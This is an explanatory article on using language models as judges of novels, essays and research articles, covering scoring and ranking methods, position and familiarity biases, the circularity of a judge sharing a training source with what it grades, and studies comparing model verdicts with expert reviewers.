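# Language models as judges of the kinds of text they were trained on

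## The proposals, and how a language model judges a text

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with further training. Researchers and companies also use language models as judges. They give the model a text, or two texts side by side, and ask for a grade, a choice or a written review. A language model used this way is a model judge. The technical literature calls the practice "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model.

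Model judges have mostly graded the output of other language models. Newer proposals would have them read human writing and help decide which manuscripts, essays and research articles reach readers. The difficulty is that a model's training corpus, the text it learned from, contains books, essays, articles, code and web pages of the kinds it would judge, and sometimes the same texts. A high grade may mean that a text is good, but it may also mean that the text resembles what was common in the corpus or that the corpus already contained praise for it.

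### More text than readers

The case for model judges starts from a shortage of human readers. arXiv is a free online repository where researchers post articles, usually before a journal has reviewed them, and volunteer moderators check the submissions. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, along with almost 9,000 support tickets in that last month. On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each person to two papers per calendar month and three active submissions at a time (Gault, 2026). It described the cap as a stopgap while it improves its moderation tools. Its moderators had been seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope" and more dense papers written by AI. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement that a fairly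 small share of authors was sending in many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate amount of the moderators' time, which could delay other people's papers by days or weeks.

The cap reduces the moderators' workload but does not add moderator hours. Avasthi (2026) objected for this reason, arguing that arXiv now sets the monthly flow of science by how many hours its volunteers can give. Even rejected submissions count toward an author's limit.

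Book publishing has had the same shortage for much longer. New novelists usually reach a publisher through a literary agent, whom they first approach with a short query letter. Uninvited letters form the "slush pile". The Millions' *A Right Fit* followed two agents at work. One had taken on four new writers in a year, only one of them from the slush pile, which put the odds for a writer without connections at roughly 1 in 11,111. The other got through 19 query letters in 14 minutes and rejected 18. In *Literary Agent Rejections Explained*, a former first reader for several agents describes an inbox that sometimes held a thousand unread submissions. The same site's *7 Common Myths About Book Publishing* says that agents do not ignore the slush pile and regularly sign authors from it. The two accounts are compatible, because the second agent's pace of about 44 seconds a letter is enough to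 read a query, though not a novel.

### What people propose

The most ambitious proposal for books is the writer Michael O. Church's *AI Can Save Literature, and Publishing Can't*. Church argues that almost nobody in publishing reads the work they are judging. According to Church, agents discard more than 99% of submissions unread because they know that a publisher's acquisitions committee wants authors with a large following. Of the ten to fifteen people on a typical committee, one or two will have read more than five pages. Church argues that online shops do no better, because their ranking systems date from a time when analysing whole books by computer was too expensive. These systems rely on "social proof", or signs that other people already like a book, which are easy to fake.

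Church's alternative is an online bookshop whose recommendation system reads the full text of every book and ignores social proof. A 58-year-old schoolteacher in Nebraska with no agent would then compete on the same terms as a celebrity. Church holds that language models can easily separate unpublishable work from publishable work, and can sometimes pick out the likely lead titles from a pool of ordinary published writing, but cannot tell an excellent novel from the *Ulysses* of our time. Church thinks they don't need that ability to clear a slush pile. The essay gives no source for its figures about agents and committees, and the former agency reader's account contradicts the first of them. Church also expects that the best way to game such a shop would be to write well, but this is true only if nothing besides the quality of the writing can affect the model's verdict.

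The blogger Philosophy Bear makes a similar proposal for essays in *I've Solved Content Discovery!* and credits Church's writing as the inspiration. Philosophy Bear argues that recognising good work is easier than producing it, for people and perhaps for machines, and that an essay by someone with 37 subscribers will go unread however good it is. Authors would submit essays to a shared repository, a model would score them against one another, and readers would see those in the top 5, 10 or 20 percent. After a trial on 57 entries to an essay contest, Philosophy Bear put the cost at 5 to 10 cents an essay with Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, or 50 cents if the larger Claude Opus is also used. At one essay per writer per week, a blogging platform such as Substack could afford it.

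Philosophy Bear also warns at length against making the model the only route to an audience. A model's mistakes are systematic, so the same sorts of essay would lose every time. And a model that matched the crowd's taste perfectly would reproduce the crowd's prejudices and give them a machine's authority.

Proposals for research articles differ in how much of the reviewing they would hand over to a model. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Replication to Redesign*, have a model rank all of a conference's submissions by comparing them in pairs, then accept the highest-ranked papers. *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026) would use a similar ranking only to find borderline papers, which would then get extra human reviews. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) concludes that models could complement human reviewers but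 should not replace them. A pilot at the AAAI-26 conference took the same approach. Its machine-written reviews included no scores or recommendations, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026).

In software, a model judge comments on a proposed change to a program before a person approves it, or the model picks the best of several versions. A model can also grade web pages for usefulness, and a search service or the developer of the next language model keeps the pages with high grades.

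### How a model learns from a corpus

All of these judges are first trained to guess the next word in a text. *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a chapter of a standard textbook, gives the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully ...", where "blue", "green" or "clear" is likely to come next but "refrigerator" is not. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The simplest kind gets these probabilities by counting. If a corpus has three sentences and two of them begin with "I", the model gives "I" a probability of two thirds as an opening word.

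Large models also predict the next word, but they use a different method. During training, the software shows the model a stretch of text, compares the model's probabilities with the word that came next, and adjusts the model's many internal numbers so that this word would have been a little more probable. (The units are actually "tokens", which are words or pieces of words.) The probabilities a model learns depend on its training distribution, which is the kinds of text in the corpus and their proportions. Jurafsky and Martin show this with two small models, one trained on Shakespeare and one on the *Wall Street Journal*. Both generate something like English, but their sentences share almost no phrases.

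A model with only this training makes a poor assistant and a poor judge. In an example from *Post-training* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a user asks an early model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, and the model replies with another request, "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." Developers add two further stages. In instruction tuning, they train the model on many thousands of instructions paired with suitable responses. In preference training, people compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. For example, when the prompt asked whether garlic helps with colds, raters preferred an answer saying that it can help but may make you stink to one saying that it might be one of the best natural antibiotics out there. In the usual version, a second model learns to predict such choices, and developers use its predictions to adjust the original model.

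A model's judgment of an essay therefore depends both on what text is usual in its training data and on which answers raters liked. The ratings mostly concern replies to users' requests, which are very different from novels. Some ratings come from language models instead of people, because developers also use models to mark the better answer.

### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a given model. To compute it, multiply together the probabilities that the model gave to each word as it came, take one over the result, and then take the Nth root, where N is the number of words:

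perplexity = (1 / P(text))^(1/N)

The root makes short and long texts comparable. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the formula with a toy language of three words, red, blue and green, and the text "red red red red blue". A model that gives every word a probability of 1/3 has a perplexity of 3 on this text, because it treats three words as equally likely each time. A second model, trained on a corpus full of red, gives red a probability of 0.8 and the other two words 0.1 each. It gives the whole text a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.04096, which makes the perplexity 1.89. The same text has a lower perplexity under the second model because that model learned from a corpus in which such texts were common.

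Perplexity therefore depends on both the text and the model, and does not directly measure merit. For that second model, "red red red red red" would have a perplexity of 1.25 and "green blue green blue green" a perplexity of 10, though neither is the better poem. A model's perplexity is artificially low on text from its training corpus, so researchers try to test models on text outside that corpus.

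### How a model judge reaches a verdict

The prompt is the written instructions that go to the model along with the text. Philosophy Bear's prompt cast the model as a judge in a writing contest and set a scale from 0 to 10, on which 5 meant a typical, competent entry and scores of 8 or above were for essays "that genuinely surprised you". The reply had to contain a line for each essay with a number on it. The model produces a score the same way it produces any other text, by continuing what it has been given. It assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, such as "6", "7" or "8", and the software takes the most probable one or draws one at random according to the probabilities. With some prompts, the model writes an assessment first, which becomes part of the text it continues when it gives the score.

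The simplest way to use a language model as a judge is single scoring, which asks it to grade one text alone. The prompt doesn't set a standard of comparison, so a 7 out of 10 might be relative to the best essays ever written or to a class of fourteen-year-olds. The grades also tend to cluster. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, rate conference papers from 1 to 10, most ratings fell around 6 and 7, which made it hard to tell strong papers from weak ones. Instructions don't reliably prevent this. Philosophy Bear told both Claude models that clustering scores between 5 and 7 was an error, but they still failed to use the full range. Layout also affects the scores. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, found that models favour score options at particular positions in the list and that changing the order of the criteria shifts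 the scores.

In pairwise comparison, the model is shown two texts and asked which is better, so each text serves as a reference point for the other. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, papers that the model chose by repeated comparison later averaged 20.0 citations, against 11.4 for papers it chose by single ratings and 8.6 for a random selection. Part of the gap between the two methods may come from extra reading. With 100,000 comparisons spread over 7,158 papers, the model read each paper about 28 times, while the rating system used three reviews per paper and a fourth call to combine them.

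Asking a model only which of two texts is better doesn't show how much better it is. Philosophy Bear settled on showing the model two essays together and having it score each one. *Before the Action* (2026), a test of how well models propose scientific hypotheses, uses five possible verdicts, from "A is significantly better" through a tie to "B is significantly better".

When a language model compares two texts, its verdict can depend on which comes first. The standard precaution is to run each comparison in both orders. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often swapping the order changes the verdict. Four language models wrote summaries of equal length for 200 science articles from *The Guardian*, and four model judges chose between the summaries in both orders. The verdict changed on 24% of pairs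 for the most consistent judge, GPT-OSS-120b, and on 53% for the least consistent, DeepSeek-V3.1. The judges usually favoured the summary next to the article in the prompt.

These rates come from a hard case, in which the summaries were close to paraphrases of one another and the judges had to name a winner. Zarei and colleagues suggest that the model chooses by position when it finds little else to base a choice on. When they allowed the answer "Equal" and had the judges reflect on each criterion separately, disagreement between the two orders fell by 44% to 65%.

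The last precaution is to repeat the comparison. Philosophy Bear entered every essay in ten matches against different rivals, presented it first in five and second in five, and averaged its scores. Averaging removes accidents, such as an unlucky draw of tokens or an unusually strong opponent, but it doesn't remove a preference that the model shows in every match, however many matches are averaged.

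### From comparisons to a ranking

A pool of 7,158 papers contains about 25.6 million possible pairs, far too many to judge. Researchers therefore collect a sample of comparisons and fit a statistical model to it, usually the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each text a single number, its strength. If essay A has strength a and essay B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

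where e is about 2.718. Only the difference between the strengths matters. If they are equal, the formula gives 1/2. If A is stronger by 1, it gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 0.73, so A should win 73% of its comparisons with B. A lead of 2 means 88%.

In practice, the verdicts are known, and a computer searches for the strengths that make the whole set of verdicts most probable. If A beat B in 73 of 100 comparisons, the best estimate of the difference in their strengths is about 1. If B in turn leads C by 1, then A leads C by 2, and the formula gives A an 88% chance of beating C, even if no judge has compared them. A small sample of comparisons can therefore rank a large pool. Zhang and colleagues obtained a useful ranking from fewer than 2% of the possible pairs, though with only about a thousand comparisons their selection was hardly better than chance. *From Isolated Scoring to Collaborative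 Ranking* (2026) adds a decision rule for conferences, which is to accept every paper above a chosen place in the ranking.

The method assumes that all the texts lie on one scale of strength. A judge that put A over B, B over C and C over A would break that assumption. Zarei and colleagues looked for such circles and found them in at most 1.7% of the triples where the judge gave the same verdict on every pair in both orders. Few triples met that condition, in the worst cases only 117 to 161 out of 800.

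The order in which the judge sees the essays also distorts the estimated strengths, and swapping the order and averaging the results only partly corrects this. Suppose A truly leads B by 1, and the judge in effect adds 1 to whichever essay comes first. With A first, the lead becomes 2, and A wins 88% of the time. With B first, the lead is 0, and each wins half the time. *Who can we trust?* (2026) points out that without an order effect, A's chance of winning when A comes first and B's chance when B comes first would add up to 1. In this example they add up to 1.38. Averaging A's two results gives 69%, which corresponds to a lead of only 0.8. The average still ranks A above B, but it makes the judge look less sensitive to differences between essays than it is. That matters when several judges vote and the software gives more weight to the more sensitive ones. On one set of real data, *OSCAR*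 (2026) found that swapping and averaging left the estimated sensitivity of one judge, Llama-4-Scout, at 54% of the value obtained by including position in the formula.

### Reliability, validity and rank correlation

All of these precautions are meant to improve reliability, which is how far repeated judgments of the same text agree. Validity is how far a judgment tracks the quality it is meant to measure. Checking validity always requires an outside measure, and people can disagree about which one to use. Zhang and colleagues used citations. Philosophy Bear used the votes of a blog's readers, and distinguished what is popularly regarded as good from "true quality", which has no easy measure.

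When both the judge and the yardstick produce a ranking, researchers compare the two with a rank correlation. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. Charles Spearman's version is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of texts, d is the difference between a text's two ranks, and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences.

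In a hypothetical case, a panel of experienced editors ranks five essays from A (best) to E (worst). A model judge ranks the same essays by length alone, but nobody knows this.

| Essay | Editors' rank | Judge's rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The squared rank differences add up to 20. Six times 20 is 120, and n(n² − 1) is 5 × 24, also 120, so the rank correlation is 1 − 120/120 = 0. Yet the judge is perfectly reliable. It gives the same ranking every day, swapping the order of two texts doesn't change its choice, and its comparisons never form a cycle.

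Length is a realistic choice for the example. Before Zarei and colleagues equalised their summaries, the longer one won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner, even though the average difference was only 13 or 14 words. They describe their own tests as measures of self-consistency. Such tests can expose a bad judge, because if a verdict changes when two texts swap places, at least one of the verdicts must be wrong. They cannot certify a good judge, because a judge can be consistently wrong. If the judge in the table had ranked the essays by how closely they resembled its training corpus, it would have passed the same tests.

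## What follows in theory when judge and text share a source

A consistent judge can still be wrong, and how wrong depends on what its training corpus contains and how it is connected to the texts it judges. The judge and the texts share a source if both derive from the same corpus, the same model or related models. This can happen in five ways.

### Five kinds of shared source

The judge may have been trained on the text it grades. A model that grades the first chapter of *Pride and Prejudice* was almost certainly trained on the novel, along with two centuries of praise for it. Researchers use the term "memorisation" for a model's retention of a particular text or of facts about it, such as its reputation. Memorisation could lead the model to give the chapter a high grade for reasons unrelated to its prose.

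A text can also be new to the judge and still resemble its training data. An unpublished murder mystery set in an English country house is like thousands of earlier ones, while a novel in an invented dialect is like very few. The mystery is more familiar to the judge, meaning more predictable or better known, regardless of who wrote it.

Sometimes the judge, or a related model, wrote the text. In the software experiments of *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), all agents and judges used models from one family. The paper lists this as a weakness because its results cannot separate faults of model judges in general from faults of that family. A judge may also show self-preference, a tendency to rate its own output above other text of equal quality.

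Suppose an editor consults models from three companies, all trained on much of the same public web. If that material misleads one model about a manuscript, it may mislead all three, and their agreement will look like independent confirmation. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even two kinds of judge that were built differently tended to make mistakes on the same items. Shared training is one possible cause, but the data could not separate it from others, such as disagreement among the human raters.

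Finally, a developer might have a model grade a million machine-written texts and train the next model on those with high grades. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists this kind of filtering among the established uses of model verdicts. The first judge's preferences then change which kinds of text are familiar to the next judge.

### The circularity argument

The worry about shared sources can be set out as an argument with three premises and a conclusion.

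1. A model judge gets its standard of good writing from its training corpus.
2. The texts it judges come from that corpus, or from people and models that learned from the same writing.
3. Nobody can use a standard to show that the source of the standard is sound.
4. Therefore the judge's ranking shows which texts are typical or praised, and not which are good.

Apart from the influence of preference training, a model's standard for judging text does come from its corpus. But the corpus includes reviews, teachers' comments, editors' corrections and advice to authors as well as stories. Perhaps a thousand stories in it end with the hero waking from a dream, and a hundred pieces of advice warn against that ending. A model continuing a story may well use the dream ending, but the same model, when prompted for a critic's assessment, may follow the advice and mark it down. Its standard can therefore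 be higher than the quality of the average text in its corpus. It will still tend to repeat the critics' blind spots, and critics write mostly about published books.

The premise that the judge and the text share a source holds best for famous books and machine-written prose. It is weaker for a research article that reports a new measurement, because the measurement does not come from the training corpus, even if every sentence around it sounds familiar. It is also weaker for computer programs, because running a program shows whether it works, even if it looks like many others.

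Human critics also learn their taste from earlier writing, so if that disqualified a judge, it would disqualify them too. In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), David Hume held that the rules of composition are only general observations about what has pleased people in all countries and ages. He thought that critics improve through practice and comparison, and that someone who has compared nothing is unqualified to judge. He defined the standard of taste as the joint verdict of critics with good sense, delicate taste, practice, wide comparison and no prejudice. Hume noticed the circularity and asked how anyone could tell such critics from pretenders. He answered that this is a question of fact, which people must settle like any other, with the best arguments they can find.

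Hume observed that readers take more pleasure in characters who resemble the people of their own age and country. To correct for this bias, he trusted admiration that lasts across ages and countries. Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome, and still pleased readers two thousand years later in Paris and London, despite changes in religion, government and language. Those audiences were not fully independent, since educated Parisians learned to admire Homer partly from the Romans, but they differed from each other far more than repeated runs of one model do.

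### When an outside check breaks the circle

The premise that nobody can use a standard to prove its own source sound has a long history in philosophy. Ludwig Wittgenstein, in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), imagines a man who is unsure when a train leaves and checks his memory by picturing the page of the timetable. The picture confirms nothing unless it can itself be tested. Wittgenstein compares this to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true. (The remark belongs to his discussion of private language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* calls every reading of that discussion controversial, but the newspaper example is clear without it.)

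Running a model judge a second time can expose an error caused by random sampling, but not one that the model makes on every run. A different model trained on much the same corpus may repeat errors that come from that corpus, much as two newspapers can print the same false report from one news agency.

William Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, worked out what such a check can and cannot do. Suppose I defend eyesight by its track record. You believe there is a goldfinch outside the window, I look and see one, and after many such cases I conclude that sight is reliable. That conclusion isn't among my premises, but I am entitled to the premises only if I already rely on sight. Alston called this epistemic circularity and argued that it need not ruin the argument. If sight is in fact reliable, my observations may be justified, and they may support the conclusion. But the argument cannot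 rationally persuade anyone who really doubts sight. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* quotes Alston's later admission that the same can be said of crystal-ball gazing. If crystal-ball gazing is reliable, its own record can show that it is, but this doesn't help someone decide whether to trust it.

A judge may be good even if the only defence of it is circular, so the circularity argument supports a weaker conclusion. The judge's rankings could track quality, fame or how ordinary the prose is, and we can't tell which from the rankings alone.

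Alston thought that every good argument for the reliability of sight or memory relies on sight or memory somewhere. He called such sources of belief "basic". A model judge is not basic in this sense, because people can read the manuscript, run the program, or plant an error in an article and see whether the judge finds it. These are outside checks, meaning evidence about a text's quality that does not come from the judge or the source it shares with the text.

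A check that relies on the source being tested is easily mistaken for an independent one. In an example from the philosopher Jonathan Vogel, retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a driver named Roxanne believes whatever her petrol gauge reads. Each time it reads "full", she records both the reading and that the tank is full. After many such entries she concludes that the gauge is always right, though she has never checked the tank itself. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports a similar problem. Human experts had scored only 15 of its 54 code samples, and a model calibrated on their scores had labelled the other 39. The paper therefore had an independent check on its judge for only 15 samples, and for the rest it measured agreement between the judge and another model.

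An outside check also has limits. In a story that Hume took from *Don Quixote*, two men taste the wine in a large cask. Both call it good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the cask is empty and an old key on a leather thong turns up at the bottom. The key proves that they had tasted what was there, but not that the wine was otherwise good. Similarly, a test run shows that a program gives the right output on the test, but not whether another programmer could maintain it. Human readers are a broader check but a less independent one, since they grew up on many of the books the models were trained on. A reader who has first asked a chatbot for its opinion is even less independent.

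### Whether judging is easier than writing

Philosophy Bear's premise that recognising good work is easier than producing it partly answers the circularity argument. If it holds for models, the quality of a model's own prose doesn't limit how well it can judge. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) gives the usual reason for the premise, which is that a writer has to search an enormous space of possible texts while a judge looks at only one. It argues that the difference is larger in creative work, because the writer must find something both good and new.

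Some tasks are easier to check than to do. A Hamiltonian cycle is a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. Finding one in a large network may take a very long search, but anyone can check a proposed route by following it. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), models learned to recognise valid cycles accurately without being able to produce them. A novel has no check this exact. According to *Rubric Curriculum RL*, selecting by an approximate verdict raises the expected quality but guarantees nothing.

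Memory gives another reason to expect judges to have an advantage. *The Future of Facts* (2026) points out that picking a name from a list is easier than recalling it. But people can often pick the name just because it looks familiar. Familiarity is a good enough guide for names, but the worry with novels is that the judge relies on it.

The advantage can also disappear. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) tested models on MMLU-Pro and MATH, two sets of exam questions. Without an answer key, checking a proposed answer was almost as hard for the models as producing one, and the smaller models were worse at checking. A judge with no key may have to solve the problem to know whether the answer is right. Reviewers of essays and articles are often in this position, because they have to think of the best objection to a thesis before they can notice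 that an essay ignores it.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) adds that research on this question usually gives the judge a standard and asks whether an answer meets it. Writing the standard, for example by listing every acceptable answer, requires generation and can be hard. An editor who asks a model whether a novel is good leaves the model to supply most of the standard. The paper also cites a study in which models were better at writing rules for testing programs than at telling which rules were correct.

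A model can even write better than it judges. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025), a model answers each question several times and a judge picks one answer. If at least one attempt is correct for 80 of 100 questions, but the judge picks a correct one for only 60, then on 20 questions the model produced a correct answer and the judge picked a wrong one. Hume thought that judging takes practice, writing that the skill which practice gives in making a work "is also acquired by the same means, in the judging of it".

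### An equation for familiarity

A simple equation shows what familiarity could do to a ranking:

score = quality + b × familiarity + noise

Quality is what a perfect outside check would find. The judge adds b points for each unit of familiarity, and noise is whatever changes from one run to the next. Suppose b is 0.8. Leaving noise aside, text A, with a quality of 6 and a familiarity of 2, scores 6 + 0.8 × 2, or 7.6. Text B, with a quality of 7 and a familiarity of 0, scores 7, so the judge rates the worse text higher.

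Rerunning the judge and averaging its scores makes this worse. Suppose the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 1 point. A beats B about 66% of the time if the judge scores each text once, and about 98% of the time if an editor averages 25 scores for each. B can win in the long run only if its lead in quality is greater than b times the difference in familiarity, which is 1.6 points here.

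Nobody can work out b from the scores alone. A judge with b = 0 would also give 7.6 and 7 if those were the true qualities of the two texts. Telling these cases apart requires a measure of quality that doesn't come from the judge. For example, experts might rate two texts as equal in quality when one is more familiar to the judge by 2. If the judge's average scores for those texts differ by 1.6, then b is 0.8.

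Correcting for a suspected bias without that knowledge can make a judge less accurate, as *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found with length. In SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries, people also gave longer summaries higher scores (a correlation of 0.79), so correcting the judge for length made it worse at finding the best summaries. On a second collection, Nectar, the same correction reduced the judge's success at finding the top two of seven answers from 0.58 to 0.52. But the "true" ranking in Nectar came from GPT-4, which also gives detailed answers higher scores, so that result compares one model with another.

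Familiarity may sometimes behave as length did in SummEval. Clear sentences are usually easier to predict than muddled ones, so some of a familiar text's advantage may be deserved. If the better texts are always the more familiar ones, a positive b doesn't change their order. It misplaces texts that are good but strange or bad but familiar.

### How much a panel adds

An editor who distrusts one judge might average the scores of several. How much this helps depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes. Suppose n judges are equally accurate, each with an error variance of v (the average squared size of its errors, if they average zero), and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of r. The variance of their average error is then

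v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

With m fully independent judges it would be v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Eight judges with a correlation of r = 0.3 are worth about 2.6 independent ones (8/3.1). Doubling the panel to sixteen raises this only to 2.9, and at that correlation a panel of any size is worth at most 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

The familiarity equation shows how such a correlation could arise. Suppose all eight judges have b = 0.8 and find the same texts familiar, and that familiarity has a variance of 1 across the manuscripts. The shared part of each judge's error then has a variance of 0.8², or 0.64. If each judge also has private noise with a variance of 1.49, the correlation between any two judges is 0.64/(0.64 + 1.49), or 0.3. As the panel grows, the private noise averages out and the 0.64 remains. The correlation does not capture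 an error that is the same on every text, such as a grade that is always a point too high, but such an error doesn't change the ranking.

### The limit on saving human labels

True marks from people are much more expensive than a model judge's, so if outside checks are necessary, a natural plan is to have people mark a few answers and let the judge mark the rest. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved a limit on how much this plan can save. They studied the evaluation of new language models, where each answer is marked right or wrong to find the share that is right.

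A judge's marks, used on their own, can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge would answer 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model X gets the same 70 right and 10 more, while model Y gets the same 70 right and 20 more. If the judge marks by its own answers, it accepts X's 70 shared correct answers and the 20 that both got wrong, for a score of 90. Y shares only 10 wrong answers with the judge, so it scores 80 despite being more accurate. Dorner and colleagues proved that this reversal always happens when the questions have two possible answers and every evaluated model is right wherever the judge is. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found a milder form in practice, where judges overrated models less accurate than themselves.

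The remedy is to have people mark a small random sample, measure how far the judge's average is off, and subtract the difference. If the judge reports 90% on ten thousand answers but runs 10 points too high on the sample that people marked, the corrected estimate is 80%. This removes the bias, but the correction is only as precise as the human sample allows. How much the cheap marks help depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's marks and the true ones. They can make the human sample count as if it were larger by a factor of at most

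1 / (1 − ρ²)

Dorner and colleagues proved that no other unbiased method does better when the sample is random. Their main theorem is that if the judge's marks agree with the true marks at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model answers correctly, then ρ² is at most 1/2 and the factor is at most 2. A developer who needed 1,000 human labels without the judge will then need at least 500 with it, however many marks the judge gives.

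A judge can agree with the truth at a high rate and still be nearly useless. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. A judge that marks every answer right agrees with the truth 90% of the time but supplies no information. A much better judge might reject all 100 wrong answers along with 100 correct ones, and it would also agree with the truth 90% of the time. For the second judge, ρ² is 0.44 and the factor is 1.8. If the judge's knowledge is nested inside the model's, as with X and Y, Dorner and colleagues show that the factor cannot exceed 1.125.

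Their experiments fit the theorem. On the standard tests MMLU and MT-Bench, the factor stayed below 2 when the judge gave right-or-wrong marks, except when the leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. They also simulated a judge that was right only 60% of the time and otherwise chose a wrong answer at random, and it ranked the models almost perfectly. Its errors were independent of those of the models it judged, which is less likely when the judge and the text share a source.

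The bound rises when the judge is more accurate than the model, from 2 to 20 if the judge makes a tenth as many mistakes. The theorem therefore allows large savings where judging is easier than the task. A later method, in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), uses the judge's rates of correct and false acceptance in its estimate. Information about those rates also has to come from outside the judge.

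The theorem is about estimating a share, whereas an editor usually wants to find particular manuscripts. Suppose 10 manuscripts in a slush pile of 1,000 are publishable, and a judge flags 100, including all 10. The editors can find every publishable manuscript by reading a tenth of the pile. But they cannot know that the judge missed none unless they also read some of those it rejected. If they use a random sample to estimate how many of the 1,000 are publishable, the formula for the factor gives 1.1, so the judge's verdicts reduce the number they must read by only about 9%.

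## Agreement with experts on research articles

The most common outside check on a model judge is to compare its verdicts with those of human experts. Researchers give a model articles that experts have already scored or reviewed, then measure how closely its verdicts match theirs. They usually compare scores by rank correlation. To compare written reviews, a person or another model has to read both and pick the better one. Either comparison is only as reliable as the experts' verdicts, and experts often disagree with each other.

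### How far human reviewers agree

NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, has measured this disagreement twice. In 2014 its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, had two separate committees review the same 166 submissions. The committees reached opposite decisions on 43 papers, or 26%. The conference accepted about 22.5% of submissions, so two committees choosing at random would have disagreed on about 35%. More than half of the papers accepted by one committee were rejected by the other. When the organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, the committees disagreed on 23%.

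Ratings on a scale show a similar amount of disagreement. The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate working papers in economics and social science and publishes the results. In *Just Ask the Model*, Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of Unjournal evaluators on 37 papers and found a rank correlation of 0.43 between their overall ratings. Some pairs differed by 30 to 40 points on a 100-point scale. The evaluators agreed moderately about a paper's claims and evidence (0.40), much less about whether it advanced knowledge (0.18), and not at all about its openness with data and code (−0.03).

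This disagreement among reviewers limits a model's correlation with their scores. Suppose each reviewer's score is the paper's true quality plus an independent error, and the scores of any two reviewers have a correlation of r. A judge whose scores matched every paper's true quality would then have a correlation of only √r with a single reviewer, which is 0.66 if r is 0.43. A model with a correlation of 0.43 would be about as accurate as one more reviewer.

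The calculation assumes that the errors are independent. If reviewers favor confident prose or fashionable topics, and a model has learned the same bias from its training corpus, the model's scores will correlate more strongly with the reviewers' scores, but neither will be more accurate. High agreement with experts can therefore mean that a model has learned how experts judge, including their mistakes.

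### GPT-5 Pro and the Unjournal's evaluators

Klotzbücher and colleagues gave GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model, the same papers and rating criteria as the Unjournal's evaluators. On 45 papers, its overall ratings had a rank correlation of 0.52 with the average human rating. The correlation between two human evaluators was 0.43, but the figures aren't directly comparable because an average of two ratings contains less noise than one. Correcting for this lowers the model's figure to 0.44, almost the same as the human one. Both estimates are rough, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.13 to 0.66 for the human pairs and 0.26 to 0.70 for the model before the correction.

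The model agreed with people more on the order of the papers than on their scores. It rated papers 6.4 points higher on average and scored the best and worst papers closer to the middle. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement in both the level and the order of scores. On 33 of the papers, according to the study's *Appendix A*, alpha for the overall rating was 0.58 among the human evaluators and 0.33 between GPT-5 Pro and the human average. For logic and communication, the corresponding values were 0.47 and −0.12.

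Some other models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 had a raw correlation of 0.48 with the human average, though it scored papers 7.6 points lower than people did. GPT-4o mini's correlation was 0.12, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The papers were public, and several have Nobel laureates among their authors. The prompt told the model to ignore what it knew about authors, institutions and publication history, but an instruction can't remove what the model learned about their reputations in training. Klotzbücher and colleagues accept that the training data may have included parts of the papers or discussions of them.

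### The Research Excellence Framework studies

The largest body of work on this question comes from Mike Thelwall, an information scientist at the University of Sheffield, and several co-authors. They use the Research Excellence Framework (REF), a national exercise that grades the work of British university departments and helps determine their funding. In the 2021 round, expert panels rated each article, book or other output for originality, significance and rigour, from one star (nationally recognised) to four (world-leading).

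The organisers destroyed the scores of individual articles and published only how many outputs in each department received each grade. Thelwall and his co-authors therefore use the department's average in place of each article's own score. If half of a department's articles received four stars and half received three, each counts as 3.5.

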